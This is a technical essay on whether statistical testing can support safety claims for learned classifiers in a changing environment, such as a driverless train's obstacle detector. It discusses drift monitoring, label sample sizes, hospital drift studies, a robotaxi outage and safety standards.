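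A visible change may also be harmless. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) objects that ordinary shift detectors ignore how much a shift affects performance, so they raise alarms when nothing is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues propose a monitor that tries to detect only harmful shifts, for models that classify rows of a table. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on some labelled old cases while contradicting the model's earlier answers on a batch of new ones. These goals conflict when the new cases resemble the old, so the error on the old cases stays high. When the new cases differ, the model can meet both goals and that error drops. The monitor raises an alarm when the error falls below the usual level for familiar batches.

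The method matched or beat 15 others on harmful shifts in 14 data sets and was less affected by harmless ones. With *K* familiar batches for calibration and a nominal false alarm rate α, its true false alarm rate is at most α + 1/(*K* + 1), or 6% for α = 5% and *K* = 99. That limit does not cover the main benchmark results, for which the team tuned a setting on data known to be shifted. The detection theorem applies only to extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten data sets where Nguyen and colleagues checked it. A safety argument could therefore use an alarm as a reason to investigate, but could not use the absence of one as evidence that the environment is stable.

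### How long it takes to notice a doubling

With labels, the makers can simply count errors. Suppose the classifier made 1 dangerous error in 10,000 decisions when they tested it and now makes 2. They label *n* current decisions and raise an alarm if they find at least *c* errors. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of noticing the change, which statisticians call a power of 80%. With *p*₀ for the old rate and *p*₁ for the new one, the bell curve gives a first estimate:

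*n* ≈ [(1.645√*p*₀ + 0.842√*p*₁)/(*p*₁ − *p*₀)]² = [(0.01645 + 0.01191)/0.0001]² ≈ 80,000.

The standard normal curve has 5% of its area above 1.645 and 20% above 0.842. For counts as small as these, the Poisson distribution is more accurate. Using it, the makers need about 91,000 decisions, with an alarm at 15 errors. In that many decisions, they should expect 9 errors if nothing has changed and 18 if the error rate has doubled. Larger changes can be detected after far fewer decisions.

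| New rate, up from 1 in 10,000 | Labelled decisions needed | Alarm at |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 in 10,000 | 301,000 | 40 errors |
| 2 in 10,000 | 91,000 | 15 errors |
| 5 in 10,000 | 11,000 | 4 errors |
| 10 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 2 errors |

At one decision a second, 91,000 decisions take about 25 hours, but the calculation assumes that the decisions are independent. If the train meets a new scene only every 100 seconds, collecting 91,000 independent decisions takes about 2,500 hours, or half a year of service. To detect a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 2% using encounters with people instead, the makers need about 900 encounters, and few lines have that many.

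The calculation also treats the old rate as known. If that rate is estimated from an earlier test of the same size, each of the two samples needs about 185,000 decisions. If the makers repeat the check on twenty fresh batches, with a 5% false alarm rate each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

The more serious drawback is that the makers have to wait for 15 dangerous errors before the alarm is raised, and in service any of those errors could cause an accident. Counting errors can confirm a decline, but a train needs some protection before then.

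Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels and control false alarms over the whole period, however often the operator looks. A second model labels a large number of cases automatically. People label a small random sample, which shows how far the automatic labels distort the error rate:

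estimated error rate = rate on the large set by automatic labels + (rate on the small set by true labels − rate on the small set by automatic labels).

The correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, but the number of labels it saves depends on that model's quality. If the second model mislabels 1 picture in 100,000, a tenth of the classifier's error rate, the same precision takes roughly a tenth of the true labels. If it makes more mistakes than the classifier, the correction is noisier than plain counting, and Zhang and colleagues then let the estimate rely less on the second model. To save many labels for the train, the second model would have to be considerably better than the classifier it checks, and the makers might then prefer to use it on the train instead.

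One definition of a harmful shift is a change that pushes the average error rate since deployment above the original rate plus a tolerance. This average reacts slowly. If a train runs for a year with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and the rate then doubles, the average takes another year to reach 1.5 in 10,000. An average over recent months would react sooner, but it would be based on fewer errors.

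Surrogate signals need no labels and can be much faster at detecting changes because they concern common events. If the train's detector normally rejects 5% of pictures, about 3,100 independent decisions are enough to detect a rise to 6% with the same false alarm rate and power. Engineers can also monitor missing inputs, late data, disagreement with a radar and the number of emergency brakings. None of these signals measures the failure probability, so they cannot show that a claim still holds, but engineers can use them to decide when and where to label data.

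### What hospitals have measured

Medicine has the best long-term records of unchanged classifiers. Kopanitsa followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds. Kopanitsa measured the AUROC, here the probability that a random patient who goes on to have the outcome gets a higher score than one who does not. The study also used the calibration slope, which is 1 if predicted risks vary as much as real ones and less than 1 if the predictions are too extreme.

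| System | AUROC before deployment | AUROC after month 6 | Slope before deployment | Slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Risk from CT and MR images | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

All four systems declined. Kopanitsa stresses that calibration deteriorated before the ranking of patients did, which fits the first two. The imaging system's AUROC, however, had already fallen to 0.83 in the first six months, while its calibration slope was still close to 1.

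The cause of the decline is less certain. Poor calibration was much more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in patient demographics. Kopanitsa concludes that changing hospital workflows matter most, but the evidence is an association in four systems at one organisation. The association is still useful for monitoring because missing inputs are visible at once, whereas confirmed diagnoses arrived two to eight weeks later.

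A far larger study found no significant change for several years and then a sudden one. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients at risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. They recalculated it for 7.2 million veterans with fixed coefficients. No measure changed significantly between the 2016 and 2018 scores, but from 2016 to 2020 the share of flagged patients who were hospitalised or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%.

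Most of that fall follows from label shift, as the outcome dropped from 3.76% of patients to 2.97%. If the score had kept its 2016 detection and false alarm rates, this drop alone would have lowered the share to about 14.9%. The system also flags the top tenth of patients every year, so false alarms have to rise when there are fewer true cases to flag. The score detected 48% of cases in both years.

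Kolla and colleagues also attribute part of the drift to shifts in patients' use of health care and in laboratory values, which they link to the pandemic. But the model drifted just as much when they retrained it without the shifted inputs, so their data do not establish these causes.

In a third study, the model was never used in practice, which rules out feedback. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then applied it quarter by quarter to 455,496 visits up to 2023. The reasons for visits changed greatly. The model still ranked patients well, with an average AUROC of 0.875, but its forecast of the beds needed was off by an average of 7.4 beds a day.

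The paper compares this with an error of 0.04 beds in the training data. That comparison exaggerates the decline, because a model nearly always gets the average right on the data it was trained on. The range of errors across test quarters, from 0.5 to 13.1 beds, is better evidence. The worst quarter coincided with the region's first major wave of COVID-19. Retraining every six months reduced the average error to 4.0 beds, but the error still grew over the years.

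Model performance often declines over time, but not always. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland, in which models for predicting deaths in hospital remained effective for more than a year before gradually getting worse. A widely cited analysis by Vela and colleagues found that 91% of 128 combinations of model and data set degraded over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions that this figure does not estimate the proportion of pathology tools that will degrade, and calls decline a potential risk rather than an inevitable one. None of these studies gives a rate that the train's makers could use, but they do show that a good early record is weak evidence of later stability, as with the veterans' score, which looked steady for years.

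### The day the traffic lights went out

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights failed across the city, and many Waymo driverless taxis stopped at or in the middle of intersections. The company suspended its service and resumed it a day later, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

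The cars' rule for dark traffic lights was to treat the intersection as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes also asks remote staff to confirm its choice. This had worked in smaller outages, but that day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and so many requested confirmation at the same time that the replies came late. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian retelling of a Fast Company investigation, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more and says that about 60 cars had to be moved by hand.

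The stops and the suspension are well documented. The explanation comes from the company, which has not said how many crossings failed, so its figure of 7,000 successful crossings does not give a failure rate. If the explanation is right, the cars mostly recognised the dark lights, but the fallback failed. Dark lights were already a known condition, but more cars than before met them at once. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the taxis were blocking one another, which is hard to resolve for an operator who treats each car as independent.

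A railway could have the same problem. A controller who needs three minutes per request can handle 20 requests an hour. If snow causes ten trains to send four requests an hour each, the queue grows by 20 requests every hour, even though every train behaves as it did in its test.

Weather can also change the environment abruptly. In November 2026, Waymo again paused its San Francisco service when several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

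### Restrictions and triggers for re-testing

Pausing the service is an operating restriction, which is the fastest control available because it requires no labels or new classifier. In both San Francisco cases, the company paused service after cars were already stuck. A restriction works better if the operator sets a measurable trigger beforehand, such as "at most 20 km/h when visibility is below 200 metres" or "no driverless trains when more than five requests are waiting".

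Many changes to a railway are planned, so the classifier's makers can tie re-testing to those changes as well as to statistics.

| Change | Who knows first | What the makers repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New trains on the adjacent track | The operator, on ordering them | Tests with pictures of the new trains |
| A new lens or new camera software | Maintenance staff | Tests in every condition that matters |
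| More trains at night | Timetable planners | The weighting of old results |
| More people on the track | Whoever logs confirmed obstacles | The calculation of *p* with the new share |
| A new rule on what is an obstacle | The author of the rule | The labelling of old test pictures, then the test |

The method in the last row is the only reliable way to catch this kind of concept drift early, because no monitor can detect it from the images.

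*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic in the United States combines planned and automatic triggers for 17 imaging algorithms. The system alerts staff when a previously unseen scanner model appears or a value falls outside the range seen so far. Staff also check each week how often every algorithm ran. One count dropped to zero because technicians had renamed a series of images and the software no longer sent them to the algorithm, so even a sophisticated drift detector would have had no data to examine.

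*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and a stop, and a new assessment after changes to scanners, staining or software. It also advises departments to find the cause of a decline before deciding whether to retrain. If a dirty lens caused the decline, for example, retraining would adapt the classifier to the dirt.

Once no human checks every decision, labels must come from another source. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that software reports as normal without a radiologist. If a camera makes one decision a second around the clock and the railway checks a random 1% of them, it would collect 91,000 labels in about 105 days. The selection must be random because a sample of suspicious pictures would contain few of the high-confidence misses.

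### Change plans approved in advance

When monitoring shows that the classifier needs an update, retraining it produces a new program that the old test does not cover. But if every update needs a full new approval, the outdated version stays in service longer.

The US Food and Drug Administration allows a predetermined change control plan for medical devices. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, explains that the manufacturer describes the intended modifications and the procedure for making them at the start, and then does not need a new application each time it uses a new model. Under the checklist, developers should also set the thresholds that trigger a modification in advance and repeat every test they ran before the first deployment.

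For the train, such a plan might permit retraining on new pictures from the same line and camera, but not on pictures from a different camera or a wider range of weather. It would state how many fresh test pictures to use, the pass mark and how to return to the previous version. As with outlier rules, fixing these points early prevents anyone from adjusting them to suit the result.

The plan must also account for repeated testing, since each new version could pass by luck. If the plan covers ten updates, each version needs about 53,000 error-free decisions instead of 30,000 to keep the overall chance of a lucky pass at 5%.

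Salako and Muhammad refer to methods for carrying over evidence from the old version if the assessor can justify some confidence that the change was an improvement. They also describe staged deployment, in which an operator starts with little exposure and increases it as the system builds up a record of safe operation. Each stage then supports a claim about only a limited period of future operation, which suits a changing environment better than one test whose result has to hold for thirty years.

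### If no environment is unchanging

Taken literally, the 2022 condition rules out every railway, because trees grow, timetables change and people move house. A test can still support a claim about operation if the people making the claim know how much the environment can change before the claim no longer holds, and check that the change stays within that limit.

Engineers can rarely measure total variation distance finely enough to use the general bound, so a limit on one known condition is more practical. With the failure rates assumed earlier (5 in 10,000 on rainy nights and 0.5 in 10,000 otherwise), and *w* for the share of rainy nights, the overall failure probability is 0.5 + 4.5*w* in 10,000. It stays below 1 in 10,000 as long as *w* is below 11%. The operator can check this share from the timetable and the weather records, without labelling any pictures, and can move trains to the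 daytime if it gets too high. The failure rates within each condition may also change, so the operator still needs the random sample of labelled decisions.

When the environment changes slowly in unknown ways, the makers can plan around a maximum rate at which the failure probability rises. If tests support an upper limit of *b* on the failure probability, it rises by at most *r* a month, and the makers repeat the full test on new data every *T* months, then it stays below *b* + *rT* between tests. For example, 50,000 decisions without an error support a *b* of 0.6 in 10,000. If *r* is 0.05 in 10,000 and the makers repeat the test every six months, the limit is 0.9 in 10,000.

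The weak point is *r*, because the makers cannot measure it directly. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000 already takes about 300,000 labels, so a drift of 0.05 a month is too small to measure. The makers have to justify that figure from what they know about the line, such as how fast vegetation grows. They cannot set a similar limit on the effect of a power cut or a replaced lens, since either can change the pictures between one train and the next. In those cases, the claim depends on a restriction that takes effect before the next train runs.

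## Whether a safety claim can stand when the conditions hold only in part

No real railway line fully satisfies the three conditions. The test pictures are only roughly representative, the outlier rules cover only the anomalies that somebody anticipated, and the line changes a little every month. A sceptic will conclude that learned classifiers should not be used at the higher safety levels.

### The sceptical argument

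The argument has four premises:

1. If a classifier's error can kill people and nothing else would prevent the accident, the classifier needs a high SIL and therefore a tiny failure probability.
2. Only tests or experience in service can show that a learned classifier fails so rarely.
3. Tests and experience show this only if the data are representative, fixed rules govern outliers and the environment is stable.
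4. In an open environment, nobody can verify these conditions as precisely as a tiny failure probability requires.

So nobody can show that the classifier is safe enough, and a safety decision in an open environment should not depend on it alone.

Braband and Schäbe came close to this view in 2020. They saw only two ways to use AI without an extensive safety assessment: give it tasks in which errors do no serious harm, or rely entirely on a conventional system for safety. In 2022 they reported that nobody had yet obtained approval for an AI that makes a safety decision alone. They did not rule out such approval, however, and thought statistical testing was feasible where engineers can collect data automatically.

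### Testing the premises

How often a classifier may fail depends on what other safeguards protect people. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) note in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that conventional components can reduce how much must be proved about the learned component. Human oversight can do the same if the engineers allow for people's tendency to trust machines too much. The safe.trAIn project settled on a failure probability of 1%, a hundred times the limit that the hypothetical train's makers claim.

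The premise that only tests count is also open to challenge. Nobody tests ordinary SIL 4 software for 300 million hours. Assessors accept it because its developers followed strict rules, and one could write similar rules for learned classifiers. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) propose something like this for a driverless regional train. They list known weaknesses of learned systems, such as wrong labels and drifting data, and break each one down into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a set number of independent experts approved the reasons for the model's design.

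The sceptic can reply that rules work for ordinary software because engineers can check the program against a specification, but nobody can fully specify what a person on the track looks like. A classifier that passes every item on the list will still miss some people, and the list gives no estimate of how many. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, acknowledges that AI falls short of conventional good practice and that developers need other safety arguments to make up for this.

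The premise that the three conditions must hold is too strict if it means they must hold exactly. A mismatch between test and operation raises the failure probability by a limited amount, so a safety claim can tolerate a mismatch up to some size. Suppose the makers reserve half of the permitted failure probability for kinds of encounter missing from their data, and assume that the classifier always fails in them. They fix their list of kinds and then log new, independent encounters. The last column shows how many they must log without meeting an unlisted kind to be 95% confident that such kinds stay within the reserved half.

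| Permitted failure probability | Largest share of unlisted kinds | Encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (SIL 1) | 5% | 60 |
| 1 in 100 (SIL 2) | 0.5% | 600 |
| 1 in 10,000 (SIL 4) | 0.005% | 60,000 |

Many operators could log 60 encounters, and a large network might log 600, but 60,000 would take most lines decades. The sceptical argument therefore holds at the strictest level but not at the lowest, and in between it depends on how much data an operator can collect.

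### A conventional checker

Braband and Schäbe propose a second, conventional system with the required safety integrity level (SIL). It checks every dangerous decision with simpler algorithms and blocks dangerous reactions. If this system works, the classifier can make any number of errors without endangering anyone, and safety no longer depends on the three conditions.

The difficulty is that the checker has to judge the dangerous decision by itself. On the train, that decision is "track clear", so the checker must confirm that nothing is on the track, which is the task the makers wanted a learned classifier to do. In a tunnel, a laser scanner might do this by comparing the cross-section with a stored profile. But then the scanner provides the safety, and the classifier is useful only for other purposes, such as telling the control room what an object is.

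A checker that is good but not sufficient by itself saves less testing than one might expect. Suppose the classifier makes a dangerous error in 1 of 100 decisions and the checker misses at most 1 in 100 of those errors, so that at most 1 decision in 10,000 ends in an undetected dangerous error. Because the same conditions, such as fog, may cause both to fail, the makers have to measure the checker on the classifier's actual errors. To support the checker's 1-in-100 figure, they need about 300 of these errors, and the checker must catch them all. The classifier takes about 30,000 decisions to produce that many errors, and a direct test of the pair would need the same number of decisions.

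*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) tested two safeguards on a simulated train that had to read signals in a shunting yard. A checker built from classical image processing rejected a signal reported by the neural network if expected features were missing. A "safety shield" used a map of the signals and stopped the train if the network reported none where one should be. The study simulated 500 runs with each combination of safeguards.

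| Safeguards | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 |
| Checker | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Map | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Checker and map | 63.0% | 216.8 |

Without safeguards, the train was safe only because the network kept reporting stop signals that did not exist, so the train hardly moved. The checker rejected all false detections but also many correct ones, which made the combination worse than the map alone. If a signal changed back to "stop" after the train had recognised it as "proceed", the map no longer forced a stop, and a wrongly rejected detection could let the train run past the signal.

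A better network would produce different percentages, and the pictures came from recorded videos rather than real journeys. But any checker that examines only what the classifier reports will not catch what the classifier has missed, and for the train's camera those misses are the dangerous errors.

### A model of how the data arise

A mathematical proof can sometimes replace testing. If interference garbles a message completely at random, a 32-bit checksum misses the error with probability 1 in 2³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion. The proof makes it unnecessary to send 13 billion garbled messages to confirm this. Braband and Schäbe point out that such proofs, which are common for data transmission and computer architectures, require a sensible model. For learned classifiers, they want a model of at least part of the process that generates the data. They expect this to be easier for sensor data,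 whose structure comes from physics, and perhaps for methods that are easier to explain than neural networks, such as support vector machines.

The result is only as good as the model, as the "left" and "right" example showed, and pictures of a railway line are far more complicated. Braband and Schäbe therefore proposed a much smaller problem as a research challenge. An engineer receives points in a plane that belong to two classes and has to separate the classes for a safety decision, without knowing the model behind the points. The challenge is to find the assumptions under which the engineer can argue that the result meets a given SIL, and a practical way to check them. If nobody can do this, they argue, at least some kinds of AI should not be used in safety-related systems.

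Analysing the data in enough detail could also make the classifier unnecessary. Braband and Schäbe concede that engineers who do so may find it easier to derive a good statistical model than to train an AI and prove that it works.

### A narrower operating domain

An operator can also restrict the ODD to conditions that it can check. With the failure rates assumed earlier, a train that uses a human driver on rainy nights has a failure probability of 0.5 in 10,000 the rest of the time. A clock and a rain gauge are enough to enforce the rule. If the gauge fails to detect rain on one rainy night in twenty, the probability rises only to about 0.52 in 10,000.

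Engineers can exclude a condition such as heavy rain because a simple instrument can measure it. An unusual object is harder to exclude, because the train would have to recognise it first. In 2022 Braband and Schäbe asked whether engineers may put a system into service when they know that it errs on certain data, or whether they must exempt those data and everything similar. But if the classifier has missed a person in grey clothes lying on grey ballast, nobody can say how different the next scene must be before it is safe.

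Restricting the ODD after seeing the test results has the same effect as deleting outliers after a test. Suppose a classifier fails in 3 of 10,000 decisions in each of ten conditions, and its makers test 3,000 decisions per condition. On average, about four conditions will show no errors. If the makers keep only those four, they have 12,000 error-free decisions and can claim an upper limit on the failure rate of 2.5 in 10,000, which is below the true rate. They would need a fresh test in the smaller domain.

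### Training for robustness

Robust training aims to reduce the error in the worst condition instead of the average error. If the failure probability is at most *c* in every condition, it is at most *c* for any mix of them, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. If robust training gave the train's classifier a failure probability of 0.8 in 10,000 in every kind of weather, the classifier would be slightly worse than before on fine days, but the claim of 1 in 10,000 would still hold however the weather or timetable changed.

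The makers would have to prove this separately for each condition, with about 30,000 error-free decisions in each. The guarantee also covers only mixtures of the conditions tested, so it excludes a new camera that changes the failure rates or a condition nobody listed.

The measured gains give little reason to rely on robust training alone. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared many methods for coping with new environments on image benchmarks, and none beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. The coverage sample in Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's census experiment also brought only a small gain, and training on outliers reduced accuracy in Li and colleagues' tests. Robust training may produce a better classifier, but the makers still have to measure any improvement.

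### Claims that list their assumptions

A safety claim can state the conditions it depends on. The train's makers might promise at most 1 dangerous error in 10,000 decisions as long as rainy nights make up less than 11% of decisions, the camera stays the same, and nobody changes the definition of an obstacle. If one of these conditions fails, the operator withdraws the claim and suspends driverless service until the makers have repeated the tests.

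This protects passengers only if somebody notices a failed assumption soon enough. Suppose the failure probability is 0.6 in 10,000 when all the assumptions hold and 21 in 10,000 when one of them fails. To keep the yearly average below 1 in 10,000, a failed assumption may go unnoticed for at most 2% of the operating time, or about a week a year. Doubts about the assumptions also add up. If the makers are 99% sure of each of ten assumptions, they may be only 90% sure that all ten hold. If they also treat the 95% from the test as a degree of belief, their confidence in the whole claim could be as low as 85%.

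AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, organises such a claim in six stages, from defining the scope to deployment. At each stage the developers complete a template with a claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions behind it and the reasons the evidence is sufficient. For the data, they must address relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. In one example, 43 kinds of road sign, seven kinds of weather, seven times of day and eight degrees of occlusion make 16,856 combinations, and the developers have to explain why any missing combinations do not matter. They must also monitor the main assumptions once the system is in use. For instance, if a car's pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight, the car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

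AMLAS leaves the hardest judgements, such as how much data is enough, to the developers. It assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct. It refers developers to other guidance for evidence that the component remains safe in operation, so it helps least with the condition of a stable environment.

Hawkins and colleagues also want the final test data to be hidden from the model's developers and to include many realistic cases that could make the model fail. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but estimating the failure probability still requires weighting the cases by how often they occur in use, or a second test set that is representative.

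Even careful authors can overlook an assumption. In another AMLAS example, a car takes a majority vote over several pictures to compensate for a pedestrian detector's errors on single pictures. The vote helps much less if the errors occur together, as with the airport signs in Pai's aircraft system, and the example does not mention whether the errors are independent.

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts two existing standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. The contents list of ISO's draft includes applying ISO 26262 to AI development and connecting that work with safety activities for the whole vehicle. Salako and Muhammad describe the document as a framework for building convincing safety claims. A manufacturer that uses it still has to argue that its data suffice for its ODD.

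UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, helps assessors examine whether a safety case is thorough. Braband and Schäbe criticised the 2019 draft because it specified what developers should argue but not how. According to the draft's preface, conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

### The next edition of IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. Braband and Schäbe think this applies only to control systems that respond to their own faults in unpredictable ways, not to a frozen classifier that carries out the function itself.

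The third edition of IEC 61508 will treat AI more fully. *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the British standards body's page for the draft, divides algorithms into technology classes. Roughly, existing safety standards are enough for class I, class II needs additional methods, and for class III nobody can yet name methods that would be enough. The standard applies directly to class I, and to class II only in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft scope provides no way to apply the standard to class III algorithms, although safety integrity levels (SILs) can apply to the hardware that runs them. A neural network that detects obstacles probably belongs in class II at best.

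The 2024 ISO/IEC technical report describes methods but sets no requirements. The new specification is meant to set them. Its first part covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. Braband and Schäbe prefer the latter arrangement. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project entry.

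The revision of IEC 61508 is further along. IEC registered the final text of part 2 in May 2026. It lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on part 7, which contains a revised annex on software "proven in use". The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

### Evidence gathered in use

In shadow mode, which Braband and Schäbe call idle mode, the data come from the actual line and its mix of conditions, and the classifier's errors harm nobody. The makers still have to assume that the line will stay as it was during the trial, and that people will behave the same way once the classifier controls the brakes.

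A single error rate from such a trial can hide weak spots. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD into situations, such as fog at dusk, and keep a separate estimate for each. If the detector has found *r* people in a situation and missed *s*, the estimated detection rate is

(*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2),

and the uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). With no data, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty 100%. If the system is only 80% sure which situation it is in, it adds 0.8 of the observation to that situation and divides the rest among the others.

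They tried this on a neural network and a public collection of driving pictures.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.01% |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.05% |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.5% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 8.3% |

The overall rate does not show that the detector missed most people in fog. Herd and colleagues suggest using such results to restrict the ODD or to direct further testing. They place fog at dawn or dusk among the situations where detection appears adequate but uncertain. That is too generous, because even the upper 95% limit on the detection rate would be only 42% if the 22 cases were independent. Cases from the same picture are not independent, so more data would be useful, but an operator should restrict the ODD first.

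Small recording errors can also distort the estimates for rare situations. If the system wrongly recorded 1% of the clear-day cases as fog, the estimate for fog would double to about 51%, and its uncertainty would fall from 8% to 3%. By Herd and colleagues' own formula, such mistakes can both blur the differences between situations and create false confidence, although they conclude that the mistakes mainly blur the differences and do not create false confidence.

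Sorting observations by situation lets the makers recalculate the overall failure rate when the mix of situations changes. The method still assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays the same and that the list of situations is complete. It also gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so years of good results can hide a recent decline in performance. The paper states all three limitations.

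Staged release, which Salako and Muhammad discuss under the name "confidence bootstrapping", asks less of the evidence, because past operation only has to justify a limited next step. A simple calculation illustrates the idea. If every failure probability is equally likely beforehand, the chance that *n* decisions without a failure will be followed by another *m* without a failure is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

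To keep this chance at 95%, each stage can add only about 5% to the experience so far. Growing from 10,000 decisions to 100,000 would take about 45 stages.

Confidence from other sources allows much longer stages. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the system never fails dangerously. If each stage is as long as all earlier stages combined, the chance of a failure in the next stage is at most 2.6%, even under the worst assumptions about the remaining 10%. But nobody can reasonably be 90% sure that a learned classifier has no dangerous errors. The assessor would have to assume a small failure probability instead, and its effect grows with the length of the stage.

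Each stage must also resemble the previous ones. Adding trains on the same line at least keeps the scenery the same, but adding a new line does not. More vehicles can also overload the fallback, as happened during the San Francisco power cut.

### A metro tunnel and an open road

Two cases show the difference between low and high safety levels. In the first, a classifier looks for obstacles in a metro tunnel. Other protections, such as platform doors and access controls, keep most people and objects out, so the risk analysis gives the classifier SIL 1 and a limit of 1 failure in 10 encounters. The tunnel has no weather or low sun, and its operator controls the lighting and knows about most changes in advance. Braband and Schäbe note that driverless operation is already normal in metros and that railways have simpler operating conditions than roads.

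Suppose the operator lists ten kinds of obstacle, from a maintenance worker to a fallen cable. The makers stage 59 independent encounters with each, and the classifier detects the obstacle every time. These results support a 5% limit on the miss rate for every kind, however often each occurs. The other 5% is for kinds not on the list. If the network's next 59 incidents involve only listed kinds, the claim is complete, with 95% confidence. At six staged encounters a night, the 590 tests take about 100 nights. An assessor can check all of this, including two further requirements: that the dummies resemble real obstacles, and that smoke or a failed lamp has its own tests or a fallback.

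In the second case, a classifier is the only means of detecting people in a car on open roads, with a SIL 3 limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Demonstrating this directly takes 30 million hours without a failure. A thousand cars that each drive 5,000 hours a year would need six years, during which the manufacturer could not change the software and the roads would have to stay the same. Nobody can list every object that may appear on a road, and stopping in a traffic lane is not always safe.

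The driverless taxis now in service do not refute the sceptic, because companies run them in limited areas and equip them with several kinds of sensor, so no single classifier decides alone. After one year without a dangerous failure, the operator of the thousand cars can still support a weaker claim, that dangerous failures occur at most 6 times per 10 million hours with that software, in those cities and under that year's conditions.
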